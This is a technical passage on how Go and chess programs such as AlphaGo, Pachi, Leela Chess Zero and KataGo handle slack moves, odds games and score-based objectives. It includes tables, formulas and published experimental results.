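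All five games of that match ended in resignation, so there are no final margins to examine, only individual moves. The clearest example comes from Bill Spight, who discussed move 264 of the fifth game in the forum thread. AlphaGo, playing White, could choose between two small reverse sente endgame moves, which stop the opponent from making a profitable move that the player would have to answer. By Spight's count, AlphaGo chose the one worth 1 point over the one worth 1.25. He called it a "misstep" rather than a mistake, because it did not lose the game and may not have lost even a point.

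In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of a match that it won 3–0. The margin alone can't show that AlphaGo gave points away, because a game that was close throughout could end the same way, but people often cite this game as an example of slack play.

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, found stronger evidence when he reviewed games that AlphaGo had played against itself. He often saw the winning side carelessly lose points in the endgame, for example by leading by 1.5 or 2.5 points with about 20 moves left and then winning by half a point. He attributed this to AlphaGo's objective, since the result was already certain. Because AlphaGo played both sides, no other player could exploit a wrong evaluation.

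Other programs did lose games this way. In the forum thread, a player, Uberdude, described Zen's loss to the Korean professional Park Junghwan at the World Go Championship. Zen was of top professional strength at the time, and another professional, Kim Jiseok, had judged it to be ahead by about the value of komi. Zen then lost part of its lead, probably through slack moves. Near the end it misjudged a group of dead stones and had trouble with the komi and the scoring rules. The points it had given up might have been enough to make up for those errors.

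### Two reasons for a slack move

Some slack moves make a win safer, like the earlier hypothetical move that won more often but by a smaller margin. If final margins follow a bell curve, the chance of winning depends on the average lead divided by the standard deviation. For example, a move that cuts the average lead from 8 points to 5 raises the chance of winning if it also reduces the standard deviation from 6 points to below 3.75.

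Other slack moves do not make the win safer. The program plays them because it is too far ahead for its estimates to separate good moves from bad ones. The table assumes that playout scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column gives the number of playouts per move needed before the effect of one extra point is twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

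| Average lead | Win rate | Gain from one more point (percentage points) | Playouts needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 84.1% | 2.3 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 97.7% | 0.49 | 6,700 |
| 30 | 99.87% | 0.04 | 63,000 |

A program that averaged scores would need about 800 playouts regardless of its lead. Counting wins gives the program the right goal, but the count becomes less informative as the lead grows.

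More playouts can't remove all the errors. As lightvector pointed out, a program that runs millions of playouts has very little sampling error, and the remaining errors come from poor moves in the playouts. The value network also has errors. At a 20-point lead, an error of half a percentage point in win probability is as large as the effect of a one-point change in the score. At a 30-point lead, it is larger than all the win probability the program could still gain.

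When the estimates are this close, details of the search decide the move. The exploration bonus in AlphaGo's search is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for a move and N is its number of visits so far. If two moves have equal average values, the search picks the one with the larger bonus each time, so their visits end up roughly proportional to P. A move with a probability of 40% gets about four times as many visits as one with 10%. AlphaGo plays the most visited move, and the policy network in its search had learned from human games, so when moves are nearly tied, it tends to play the one people would most likely choose. That move is often sensible, but it may not keep the most points.

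Althofer (2008), in *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations*, showed the effect in a game so simple that anyone can spot the bad moves. Each player has one stone in a separate lane and moves it one or two squares per turn, and the first to reach the end wins. Two squares is always at least as good as one. The program ran a fixed number of random playouts after each move and chose the move with the most wins. Black moved first with 6 squares to go, while White's distance varied. Althofer counted how often Black began with a slow single step in 10,000 games:

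| White's distance | With perfect play | Slow first steps, 16 playouts per move | Slow first steps, 64 playouts per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | White wins | 1,775 | 80 |
| 5 | Black wins, with no turn to spare | 396 | 0 |
| 6 | Black wins, with no turn to spare | 465 | 6 |
| 8 | Black wins, with a turn to spare | 2,399 | 438 |
| 10 | Black wins, with two turns to spare | 4,912 | 4,453 |

With White 10 squares away, Black's first move was close to a coin toss even with 64 playouts, but Black still won every game. The program played worse, taking the slow step more often, both when it was far ahead and when it was losing. With 8 playouts per move, Black won 8,573 games from a distance of 5 and only 8,228 from a distance of 6, although a distance of 6 is easier for Black. The same program played White, so these figures also reflect White's mistakes.

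The AlphaGo self-play games that Redmond described fit the second explanation better. With 20 moves left and a lead of a point or two, giving up a point without settling anything doesn't make the win safer. Move 264 against Lee looks similar, since it was one small endgame move in place of another. A slack middle-game move is harder to classify, because it may have removed a threat that only a deep search would reveal.

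AlphaGo stops giving away points when its lead is down to half a point because its search can then reach the end of the game. At that stage, giving up one more point would turn a certain win into a certain loss. Spight likewise expected any strong program to find the larger move by reading whenever that move decided the game.

### Threats that cannot work

Lee won the fourth game of the match. AlphaGo had not predicted his move 78 and was in trouble by move 85. Its play then deteriorated. In *Wishful Thinking*, Anders Kierulf, the developer of the Go program SmartGo, singles out moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily answer. Each lost points or at least gave up a later opportunity.

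An outcome-only program that is behind should take risks that have some chance of working, but these threats had almost none against a professional. According to Kierulf, AlphaGo's search found the right answer to the threat but also included lines in which the opponent played elsewhere, and averaging in these lines made the threat look better than it was.

Made-up numbers show why this does more harm when a program is behind. Suppose the opponent ignores the threat in 5% of the simulations:

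| Program's situation | Ordinary move | Threat, if answered | Threat, if ignored | Threat, as averaged by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 10% | 8% | 90% | About 12% |
| Ahead | 80% | 78% | 99% | About 79% |

If the opponent answers the threat, making it lowers the program's chance of winning by two percentage points, whether the program is ahead or behind. If the opponent ignores the threat, the program gains more when it is behind. The search therefore prefers the threat when the opponent ignores it in more than 2.4% of simulations if the program is behind, but only above about 9.5% if it is ahead. As a result, the same small flaw in the search can go unnoticed while a program is winning and spoil its play once it is losing.

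AlphaGo's playouts probably made this worse. The policy that chose their moves matched human experts' choices only 24% of the time, so it could easily miss the one correct answer to a threat. Kierulf suggested that where the opponent either answers or doesn't, the search should assume the best reply instead of averaging. Coulom had found in Crazy Stone that averaging made a position look worse than it was for the player to move. After a threat, that player is the opponent, so averaging underrates the opponent's defence. But with few simulations, taking the best reply made the position look better than it was, because the best-looking move is often just a lucky one. Coulom's program used a mixture of the two.

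Kierulf inferred all this from the moves, without access to AlphaGo's search. But other programs that used playouts had similar trouble. The Alberta notes show a Hex position in which every White move loses. After 17,500 simulations, MoHex, the opponent in the Hex study, still gave its chosen move a 53% chance of winning, because random moves rarely find the narrow line of play that wins for Black.

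The notes also cover the third game between Zen and the professional Cho Chikun in 2016. Zen, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 64% at move 137, but its playouts were missing Cho's best defensive moves. Its moves 156 and 158 gained little, and Cho guessed from them that Zen was in trouble. By move 164 its estimate had fallen to 48%, and its operator resigned a few moves later.

Baudiš described the problem in *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011), five years before the Lee match. A strong player who gives a weaker one a large head start usually waits patiently for mistakes, and in an even game sets up complications that are hard to read. Ideally, a program maximising its chance of winning would find a sophisticated trap. In practice, Baudiš wrote, it tends to choose the move that the playouts misjudge most, which the opponent can often easily refute.

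### Dynamic komi

Baudiš tested a remedy called dynamic komi in his own program, Pachi. The program changes komi during its search but leaves the actual score alone. Suppose it leads by 20 points and has a 97.7% chance of winning, as in the table of leads above. If it gives its opponent 20 imaginary points, its estimate falls to 50%, and one more point again adds 4 percentage points to its chance of winning instead of about half a percentage point. In effect, the program now maximises its chance of winning by more than 20 points. When it is losing, it can give itself imaginary points instead and try to keep the deficit below a certain size until the opponent makes a mistake.

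Go players had long suggested this, but according to Baudiš, most programmers were sceptical because it deliberately puts wrong information into the search. The programs Many Faces of Go and Aya already used versions of it.

The simplest version was for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Pachi counted 7 points for each extra stone and reduced the total steadily to zero by move 200. With six stones, it began with 42 imaginary points and had 21 left at move 100. A stone is worth about 14 points, but the exact value Pachi used made very little difference.

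A second version worked in any game. During its search, Pachi repeatedly checked its estimated win rate. It gave the opponent one more imaginary point when the rate was above 50% and took one back when it was below 45%. If it was losing, it could give itself up to 30 points. The settings that worked best kept Pachi slightly behind by its own estimate. Althofer's program also did best in positions that were balanced or slightly unfavourable.

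Near the end of a game, one imaginary point can turn a nearly certain win into a nearly certain loss. Pachi therefore recorded the imaginary komi at which its estimated chance of winning had fallen below 45% and never gave the opponent that much again. It also stopped giving itself points when the game was 95% complete, so that it would resign lost games.

A third version adjusted komi according to the average score in the playouts. Baudiš played even games between Pachi with and without dynamic komi:

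| Version of dynamic komi | Time per game | Wins against Pachi without it |
|---|---|---|
| Based on average score | 3.6 minutes | 46% ± 2 |
| Based on win rate | 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Based on win rate | 10 minutes | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Based on win rate | 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Based on win rate | 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

Against GNU Go, the version based on win rate raised Pachi's score only from 27.3% to 29%, within the margin of error. The smaller gain is a useful warning that a program can look better against a copy of itself than against other opponents.

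The benefit was clearer in handicap games. When Pachi received stones, both the simple version and the one based on win rate helped. When it gave stones, only the win-rate version helped. At these fast speeds, GNU Go's weakest setting still did better with extra stones than Pachi did, though Baudiš cautioned that its opponent was a stronger setting of the same program.

AlphaGo did not use dynamic komi. Kierulf, who used it in SmartGo, thought it would not work well in AlphaGo. AlphaGo's value network had been trained to predict the winner with komi fixed at 7.5, so it could not predict the winner at other values. AlphaGo could have rescored its playouts with a different komi, but that would have changed only half of each evaluation.

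Dynamic komi did not fix this problem in other programs either. Nakamura and Ishida (2015), in *Findng Optimal Variations using Difference Games in MCTS*, still listed bad endgame play in nearly won positions as a defect of strong Monte Carlo programs. They proposed comparing endgame moves with difference games, a tool from the mathematical theory of games.

### A small bonus for points

Pachi also used a simpler remedy, which Baudiš credits to another program, Fuego. Instead of recording 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it recorded:

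value = 0.92 × result + 0.04 + 0.04 × (margin / 40)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The margin is negative for a loss and is capped at 40 points either way. A half-point win is therefore worth 0.9605, a win by 40 or more is worth 1, and a half-point loss is worth 0.0395. One extra point within the cap adds 0.001, so it takes about nine extra points to make up for a one-percentage-point drop in Pachi's chance of winning.

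The bonus hardly affects play in close games. At a 20-point lead in the earlier table, one more point still raises the win rate by 0.49 percentage points, far more than the bonus is worth. At a 30-point lead, it raises the win rate by only 0.04 percentage points, so most of the extra point's value comes from the bonus. Under the same assumptions, Pachi would need about 6,400 playouts per move to detect the extra point, compared with 63,000 without the bonus.

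Unlike dynamic komi, the bonus does little for a program that is far behind. It makes a loss by 10 slightly better than a loss by 20, but it doesn't stop the playouts from overrating an unsound threat. Baudiš suggested that giving the score more weight in some situations could improve both the program's chances of winning and the look of its moves. KataGo later made a much larger score bonus part of its objective.

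### Whether a slack move is a mistake

A slack move is not a mistake for an outcome-only program that has read the game to the end, but most slack moves come earlier, when the program is relying on estimates. lightvector argued that giving up points for no gain in such positions is almost certainly an error even if only winning matters, because the program has not proved that it won't need them. Robert Jasiek, another participant in the thread, made the same point with AlphaGo's move 79 in the fourth game against Lee. A program with occasional blind spots should keep every point it can as a margin against them.

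lightvector also explained why programmers did little about it. Points given away never lose a game on their own. The program must also have misjudged some part of the board, or it would have tried to keep them. Correcting the misjudgement prevents the loss just as well, and it also helps in games where the program isn't ahead. That is a sound argument about where to spend a programmer's time, but it is little comfort to a program that still has the blind spot in today's game.

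Students should be more careful than AlphaGo about giving up points. If Spight's counts for move 264 are right, the 1.25-point move may be at least as good as the 1-point move whatever the rest of the board looks like, and in another game the difference could decide the result. AlphaGo could safely play the smaller move because it could read the remaining moves, but a student who copies it may not be able to read them. Mike Novack considered points the best guide available to people, since the move with the best chance of winning is usually also the one that keeps the most points.

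Spight mentioned a more disciplined way for a player who is far ahead to play safe, which the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp called sentestrat. The player answers every move by the opponent that raises the stakes. The player may miss chances to gain more, but the opponent can't gain much either, except through a ko fight or a mistake. Unlike AlphaGo's late slack moves, this gives up possible gains in exchange for safety.

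Anyone who reviews games with such a program also has to interpret its percentages. In the bell-curve example, a one-point error costs 4 percentage points in an even game and about half a point at a 20-point lead. An analyst who ranked mistakes by lost winning chances would call the same endgame error trivial in the second case. The percentages may also be inaccurate. Spight's impression was that programs judged positions better after 100 moves than after 200, when they underestimated the leader's chances. He suggested checking this by comparing the estimates with how often the leader won in professional games.

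## Leela Chess Zero: finishing won games and playing from behind

Every checkmate counts the same, so a chess program that is winning has no points to give away, but it can still waste moves and pieces and sometimes lose the win. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, learns from self-play, as AlphaZero did, on volunteers' computers. According to Haque and colleagues (2021), it passed AlphaZero's published playing strength in 2020. Its developers have since changed how it plays when it is winning easily and when it starts the game a piece down.

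### Separate estimates for wins, draws and losses

Until 2019, Leela's value output was a single expected result, like AlphaZero's. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that all networks since July 2019 have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. The search still compares moves using a single number, Q, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing and runs from −1 to +1.

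A Q near zero can describe both a likely draw and a position where both sides have good winning chances, as two drawn games from a Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) final against Stockfish show. In game 53, Stockfish rated the position exactly level from move 22 onwards, but Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50 and gave both sides good winning chances. In game 71, Leela's estimates pointed to a draw from early on.

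### Why a winning program shuffles

Suppose Leela has a king and rook against a lone king. Nearly every move keeps the win, so nearly every move has a Q close to 1. An outcome-only objective doesn't favor the moves that drive the enemy king to the edge, so the program may shuffle, moving its rook back and forth without making progress. But a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Once the search reaches that draw, shuffling lowers Q and the program starts to favor moves that make progress. By then it may have few moves left to carry out a long plan.

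Leela also gave away pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes how this could happen with tablebases, which store the results of endgames under perfect play. Leela could look up only whether a position was won, drawn or lost, and only straight after a capture or a pawn move. With seven pieces on the board and an estimated 99% chance of winning, it might give up a piece to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, which raised its estimate to 100%.

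After that, Leela had to find the win itself, with less material and little help from the tablebase. The developers reported that it was "not rare" for Leela to draw or lose games in which it would have done better without tablebases. The 100% was correct assuming perfect play, but Leela didn't play perfectly. The extra piece would have made the win easier, but the objective gave the piece no value once the result looked certain.

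### Predicting the moves left

The remedy was a new output, the moves-left head, which predicts how many more turns the game will last. It can be trained on the existing training games, since the length of each is known. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced the head, which the developers hoped would make the search take shorter routes to a win and shuffle less. They also hoped to use it when generating training games, so that later networks would learn not to shuffle even without it.

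To make the prediction affect play, the developers also added a small bonus to Q:

bonus = slope × turns saved, up to a maximum of 0.03

According to *Engine parameters*, Leela Chess Zero's current documentation, the engine applies the bonus only when Q is above 0.8 or below −0.8, meaning an expected score above 90% or below 10%. A further factor reduces the bonus near those thresholds and approaches 1 as the result becomes certain. Leela Chess Zero lists a slope of 0.0027 for the TCEC season 26 final, so a move that saves about 11 turns earns the full bonus. The made-up position below uses that slope and sets the further factor to 1.

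| Move | Q | Turns saved | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rook | 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Advance a pawn | 0.990 | 10 | 0.027 | 1.017 |
| Start a risky attack | 0.960 | 40 | 0.030 | 0.990 |

With the bonus, Leela advances the pawn instead of shuffling its pieces. The bonus is capped at 0.03 on the Q scale, or 1.5 percentage points of expected score, so Leela won't give up much expected score to win faster.

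In a lost position the preference reverses, and the program favors moves that prolong the game, as Samuel's checkers program did. Leela's bonus is more limited than Samuel's method because it applies only when the result is nearly clear. This limit came with version 0.30, which raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 and made the effect start gradually, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*.

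The 2020 announcement gives no figures for game length or playing strength, so it is evidence of what the developers wanted, not of how well the feature worked. The feature is still in the documentation, and Leela used it in the season 26 final. This suggests the developers consider it useful, but doesn't show how many turns it saves.

### Starting a piece down

In an odds game, the stronger player removes a piece before the first move. If Leela starts without a knight and assumes an opponent as strong as itself, it should lose whatever it plays, so its estimated chances of winning are close to zero for every move.

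The standard Elo formula shows the effect. Suppose move A leaves Leela with a disadvantage equivalent to 800 rating points, and move B leaves it with one equivalent to 900. The table gives Leela's expected score against three opponents.

| Opponent | Move A | Move B | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as Leela | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 300 points weaker | 5.3% | 3.1% | 2.3 |
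| 600 points weaker | 24.0% | 15.1% | 8.9 |

Move A is better in every row, but in the first row a small error in the network's estimates could hide the difference. Modeling the opponent as weaker makes the difference large enough to matter. Pachi's imaginary komi had a similar effect in Go by changing the score.

Chess programmers call this assumption contempt. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes how Leela applies it. The user enters a playing strength and a rating advantage, and the program adjusts the network's win, draw and loss probabilities before the search uses them. For knight odds, the post suggests a strength of 2700 and an advantage of 250. A lower strength setting assumes that both players make more mistakes, which leads to fewer draws.

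The separate probabilities matter here because a rating advantage helps more in a complicated position than in a quiet one. These made-up figures show two positions that look equally good against an equal opponent.

| Position | Win / draw / loss against an equal | Expected score | Win / draw / loss against a weaker player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% / 90% / 5% | 50% | 6% / 90% / 4% | 51% |
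| Complicated | 35% / 30% / 35% | 50% | 47% / 28% / 25% | 61% |

A program that stored only the expected score couldn't tell the two positions apart. With contempt, Leela steers towards the complicated one. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler uses the feature to look for opening ideas. His *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* gives the example of telling Leela that the opponent is 400 points weaker, which makes it play more sharply.

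### When more search made play worse

Contempt changes how Leela evaluates positions, but an ordinary search still looks for the opponent's best reply. The longer the search runs, the more of its simulations go to that reply, and eventually it finds the answer to every trap Leela might set. According to the notes for a modified version of Leela, copied on Ecosyste.ms, play used to be strongest at around 1,000 positions searched per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Searching more positions than that weakened its play.

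The modified version uses search-contempt, which *Search-contempt* (2025) presents as a general variant of Monte Carlo tree search. The search runs normally until it has examined the opponent's options a set number of times. From then on, it keeps the share of simulations going to each reply fixed, so the simulated opponent still makes some mistakes while Leela's own moves get a deeper search.

Suppose a trap gives Leela a 60% chance if the opponent falls for it and 2% if not, while an ordinary move gives 10% either way.

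| Search | Share of simulations that fall for the trap | Value of the trap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen early | 40% | 25% | Trap |
| Ordinary, run for a long time | 2% | 3% | Ordinary move |

The trap is the better choice against anyone who falls for it more than about 14% of the time. Averaging over bad replies was a flaw in AlphaGo's search against Lee Sedol, but it helps in odds games if the simulated mistakes resemble those of real opponents.

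The drawback is that these moves are worse against a perfect opponent. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks at random can't be exploited, but one who expects rock and plays paper can lose to someone who notices. The post shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this worsens its position, and choosing pawn structures that people rarely meet. Avoiding trades when behind is the counterpart of the usual advice to trade pieces when ahead.

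### Networks for odds games

With ordinary networks, the 2023 post reports, contempt gave reasonable play with up to a rook and a knight missing but poor play without bishops. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) adds that play got worse quickly as more pieces came off, and that the network evaluated some positions as if the missing bishops were still there, neglecting the resulting pawn weaknesses. Self-play from the normal starting position rarely produces a full board with one side's bishops gone, so the network had probably seen few examples. Contempt also leaves the policy output unchanged, so the project advised searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended effect.

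The developers next fine-tuned existing networks on odds games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes the training games, in which Leela played with contempt at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human players. The networks now learned from results against an opponent that makes humanlike mistakes, so a trap that works on people could directly raise the value estimate. Marcogio9 reports that the new networks played better openings and became substantially stronger.

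This departs from pure self-play but keeps the game's outcome as the goal. Leela still gets no reward for winning back material. A program that tried to recover its lost knight as soon as possible would often choose different moves.

### Results against titled players

Earlier engines struggled at knight odds. According to Marcogio9, the best previous result at a comparable time control was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches with grandmasters. Leela has done much better, mostly in faster games. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported Leela's blitz match against Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world. The 2026 figures come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers.

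| Opponent | Handicap | Time per player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Online blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| International masters and a grandmaster, 2026 | Queen for knight | Mostly 3 minutes | Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games |
| Felix Xie, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | Leela won 32–25 |
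| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | Xiong won 20–14 |

In "queen for knight" games, Leela starts without its queen and the opponent starts without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Xiong won the prize after a losing score on the first day. The players chose whether to enter and when to stop, and the Lenderman match was unofficial, so these scores are a rougher guide to strength than tournament scores would be.

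Kaufman's description of the games matches the play that contempt should produce. Leela often aimed for closed positions, where the opponent had trouble making progress without returning material. Players who reached an endgame only about a piece ahead often failed to win it, and beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Leela generally allowed a draw by repetition when it was still far behind, which makes sense for a program that values a draw halfway between a win and a loss.

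Leela's results were partly due to the fast games, in which its opponents had very little time to convert a large advantage. Leela itself took one or two seconds per move. Its performance was over 100 Elo points lower with the extra second per move than without it, although most of the games with the extra second came after the players had gained experience against Leela. Kaufman expects its results to fall noticeably with every added minute.

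Slower games are therefore a harder test. On November 29, 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela, mostly at rook odds, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The organisers paid for wins and draws and took measures against cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) cautiously concludes that an extra rook no longer guarantees a master the win.

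The bots were still taking challenges in March 2026, when Kaufman opened a new contest in which Leela starts without its two knights. He considers this a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight but expects livelier games, because Leela takes more risks to win when it has a queen. The standard engine still has a contempt option, but its documentation doesn't list the search-contempt setting. A separate group of developers maintains the odds bots.

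## KataGo: predicting territory and adding score to the objective

KataGo's bonus for points applies in every position and is larger than Leela's bonus for shorter games, which adds at most 1.5 percentage points of expected score and applies only when the result is nearly clear. Wu trained KataGo, a Go program, by self-play, starting from random moves. The main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, the program by Tian and colleagues, with what Wu estimates was about a fiftieth of the computation.

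KataGo uses the score in two ways. During training, its network learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board. When choosing a move, the search adds a value for score to the value of winning, which, unlike the predictions, changes the goal.

### Predicting who owns each point

AlphaGo Zero's value output learned from a single result per game. Wu points out that this result follows from the final score and from who owns each point at the end. KataGo's network learns to predict the score and the ownership of each point in addition to the winner, and training penalizes wrong predictions.

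| Target | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Winner | −1.5 × log of the probability given to the actual winner |
| Owner of each point | −(1.5 / b²) × Σ o · log ô |
| Exact final score | −0.02 × log of the probability given to the actual score |
| Closeness to the final score | 0.02 × Σ (P − P̂)² |

The ownership sum covers both players at every point. For each player, o is 1 if that player owns the point at the end of the game, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it, and ô is the network's prediction of o. The board is b points wide, so dividing the sum by b² gives an average per point.

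The score needs two penalties because the one for the exact score does not depend on how far off a forecast was. Suppose Black wins by 5.5 points. One network split its forecast evenly between a win by 5.5 and a win by 3.5, and another between a win by 5.5 and a loss by 20.5. Both gave the actual score 50%, so they receive the same penalty for the exact score. The closeness penalty sums the squared differences between P and P̂, the actual and predicted probability below each possible score. The sum grows by 0.25 for every point between the two halves of the forecast, so it is 0.5 for the first network and 6.5 for the second.

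Wu argues that ownership forecasts help with credit assignment. Suppose Black loses because White takes a 20-point corner that the network had given to Black with 90% probability. Everywhere else, the network had given 97% to the right owner. Each corner point then adds about 2.3 to the ownership sum, and each of the other 341 points adds about 0.03. The corner therefore produces about 82% of the penalty, although it covers less than 6% of the board.

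The network's design helps keep the correction local. The network predicts who will own each point from the features at that point, so an error there mostly changes the features for that part of the board. It predicts the winner from features averaged over the whole board, so an error in that prediction is spread across the features for the whole board.

Wu suggests that, in general, if a result is a sum or combination of smaller events, predicting those events as well is likely to speed up learning. The developers of the Go program CGI had tried similar targets in 2018, without self-play. Wu reports that their network became better at predicting the results of human games and that the program played slightly better.

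KataGo needs a finished board to learn ownership, so its self-play games never end in resignation, unlike most of AlphaZero's chess games. Once the losing side's chance of winning stays below 5%, KataGo plays on with shorter searches and records fewer of the positions for training. When that chance is 1%, it records 28% of the positions it would otherwise keep, and the share falls towards 10% as the chance approaches zero. Wu adds that the score bonus lets the program learn from these positions even when the winner is clear.

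Go teachers often start beginners on small boards, and at least half of KataGo's training games also used boards smaller than 19 × 19. According to KataGo's description of its training methods, early learning seems to be at least as fast this way as on the full board alone, probably because shorter games give faster feedback.

Since 2020, the network has also learned to predict the search's own later estimates. Each of these targets is a weighted average:

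target = (1 − λ) × (V₀ + λV₁ + λ²V₂ + …)

V₀ is the search's estimate now, V₁ its estimate a turn later, and so on. With λ = 5/6, the current estimate gets 17% of the weight and the next one 14%. KataGo uses three values of λ, with horizons of roughly 6, 16 and 50 turns, and it has similar targets for the score. Like Samuel's and Smith's programs, KataGo learns partly from its own later estimates. The project reports slightly faster training and better forecasts of the result, but it describes its comparison from late 2022 as a partial test that illustrates the possible size of the effect.

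The network also predicts how wrong its short-term forecasts are likely to be. This expected error rises when a fight breaks out and falls once the fight is settled, and the search gives less weight to positions where it is large. Version 1.9.0 introduced this weighting in 2021, along with a change to how the search explores, and was about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous version. A prediction can therefore influence which move a program plays without becoming one of its goals.

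### What the targets added in strength

Wu measured the effect of each technique with ablation runs, which repeated the training with one component removed at a time. Each run took about two days. Networks from these runs and the main run then played about 147,000 games against each other on the full board. The table gives their ratings after equal amounts of self-play computation. The last column shows how much more training each run needed than the main run to reach the same rating.

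| Removed component | Elo | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Global pooling (lets distant parts of the board affect each other) | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Game-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Varying the length of the search between moves | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Prediction of the opponent's next move | 1255 | 1.30× |
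| Changes to exploration and policy training | 1276 | 1.25× |

Removing the ownership and score targets weakened KataGo the most, by 190 Elo points, so the complete version would win about three games in four against the version without them. The targets were still helping at the end of the runs, when the networks played at about the level of human professionals.

Part of that gap may come from the score bonus, which relies on the network's score forecast. Wu doesn't explain what replaced the forecast in the run without score targets. If that run played for wins alone, the 190-point gap comes from removing both the predictions and the bonus.

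The run without game-specific inputs received only the stones, the previous moves and the rules. The main run's network also received liberty counts, ladder marks, areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again, and a number based on komi and board size. The reduced run also lacked two small shortcuts that end games sooner. The loss of 161 points therefore doesn't show how much the ladder information helped by itself. Wu notes that these features account for only a small part of KataGo's gain in efficiency.

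The ablation runs measured strength, which is weak evidence of the order in which the networks learned concepts. A network could end up with a rating of 1139 by learning everything 1.65 times more slowly, or by learning captures on time but territory very late. Probes like those McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero could have distinguished these cases, but Wu's study contains none. For the main run, too, Wu reports only levels of play: strong amateur after 18 hours and 400,000 games, strong professional after 42 hours and a million games, and superhuman after seven and a half days.

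### Points in the utility

KataGo's search tries to maximise this utility:

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final score, positive if the player wins, and sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term is the score bonus, and c sets its weight.

The arctan curve is steep in the middle and flattens towards both ends, so a few points more or less than expected count almost in proportion, while the difference between winning by 80 and by 100 hardly counts. Wu chose this shape to encourage simple, likely gains without making the program play for huge but unlikely ones or give up too much to avoid unlikely disasters. Multiplying by 2/π keeps the curve between −1 and +1, so the bonus adds or subtracts at most c. With c at 0.5, any certain win is worth more than any certain loss.

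Dividing by b, the width of the board, makes each point count for more on a small board, where there are fewer points to win. On a 9 × 9 board, a point near the middle of the curve is worth about twice as much as on a 19 × 19 board.

Before each search, KataGo resets x₀ to the network's forecast of the average score, so the forecast sits on the steepest part of the curve. Otherwise a program 40 points ahead would be on the flat part, where losing a few points would barely lower its utility.

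The table shows how much utility KataGo loses by finishing below x₀ on the full board, with c at 0.5 and each final score treated as certain. One percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02, because a win is worth 2 more than a loss.

| Points below x₀ | Utility lost | Equivalent loss in win probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 7.7 |
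| 20 | 0.258 | 12.9 |
| 50 | 0.384 | 19.2 |

In an earlier example, Black was 7.5 points ahead and could give up three points to make a threatened group safe. By these figures, giving up three points lowers utility by about 0.05, so KataGo would make the protective move only if it raised Black's chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points. A program that maximized only its chance of winning would make the move for any gain.

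Because the final score is uncertain, KataGo's search treats it as a bell curve with the network's predicted average and standard deviation, and averages the bonus over that curve. This flattens the bonus. With a standard deviation of 19 points, one point of score is worth about 0.55 percentage points instead of 0.8.

The bonus matters most in positions where an outcome-only program plays slack moves. The table below uses the bell curve from the discussion of AlphaGo, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both columns show the gain from one more point of score, in percentage points of win probability.

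| Average lead | Gain in win probability | Value of KataGo's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

In an even game, an extra point is worth taking mostly because it makes winning more likely. At a 30-point lead, it is worth taking almost entirely for the score bonus, which stays the same because KataGo resets x₀. If x₀ stayed at zero, the bonus for an extra point at that lead would be worth only about 0.3 percentage points. Pachi's earlier tie-breaker valued a point at about 0.1 percentage points.

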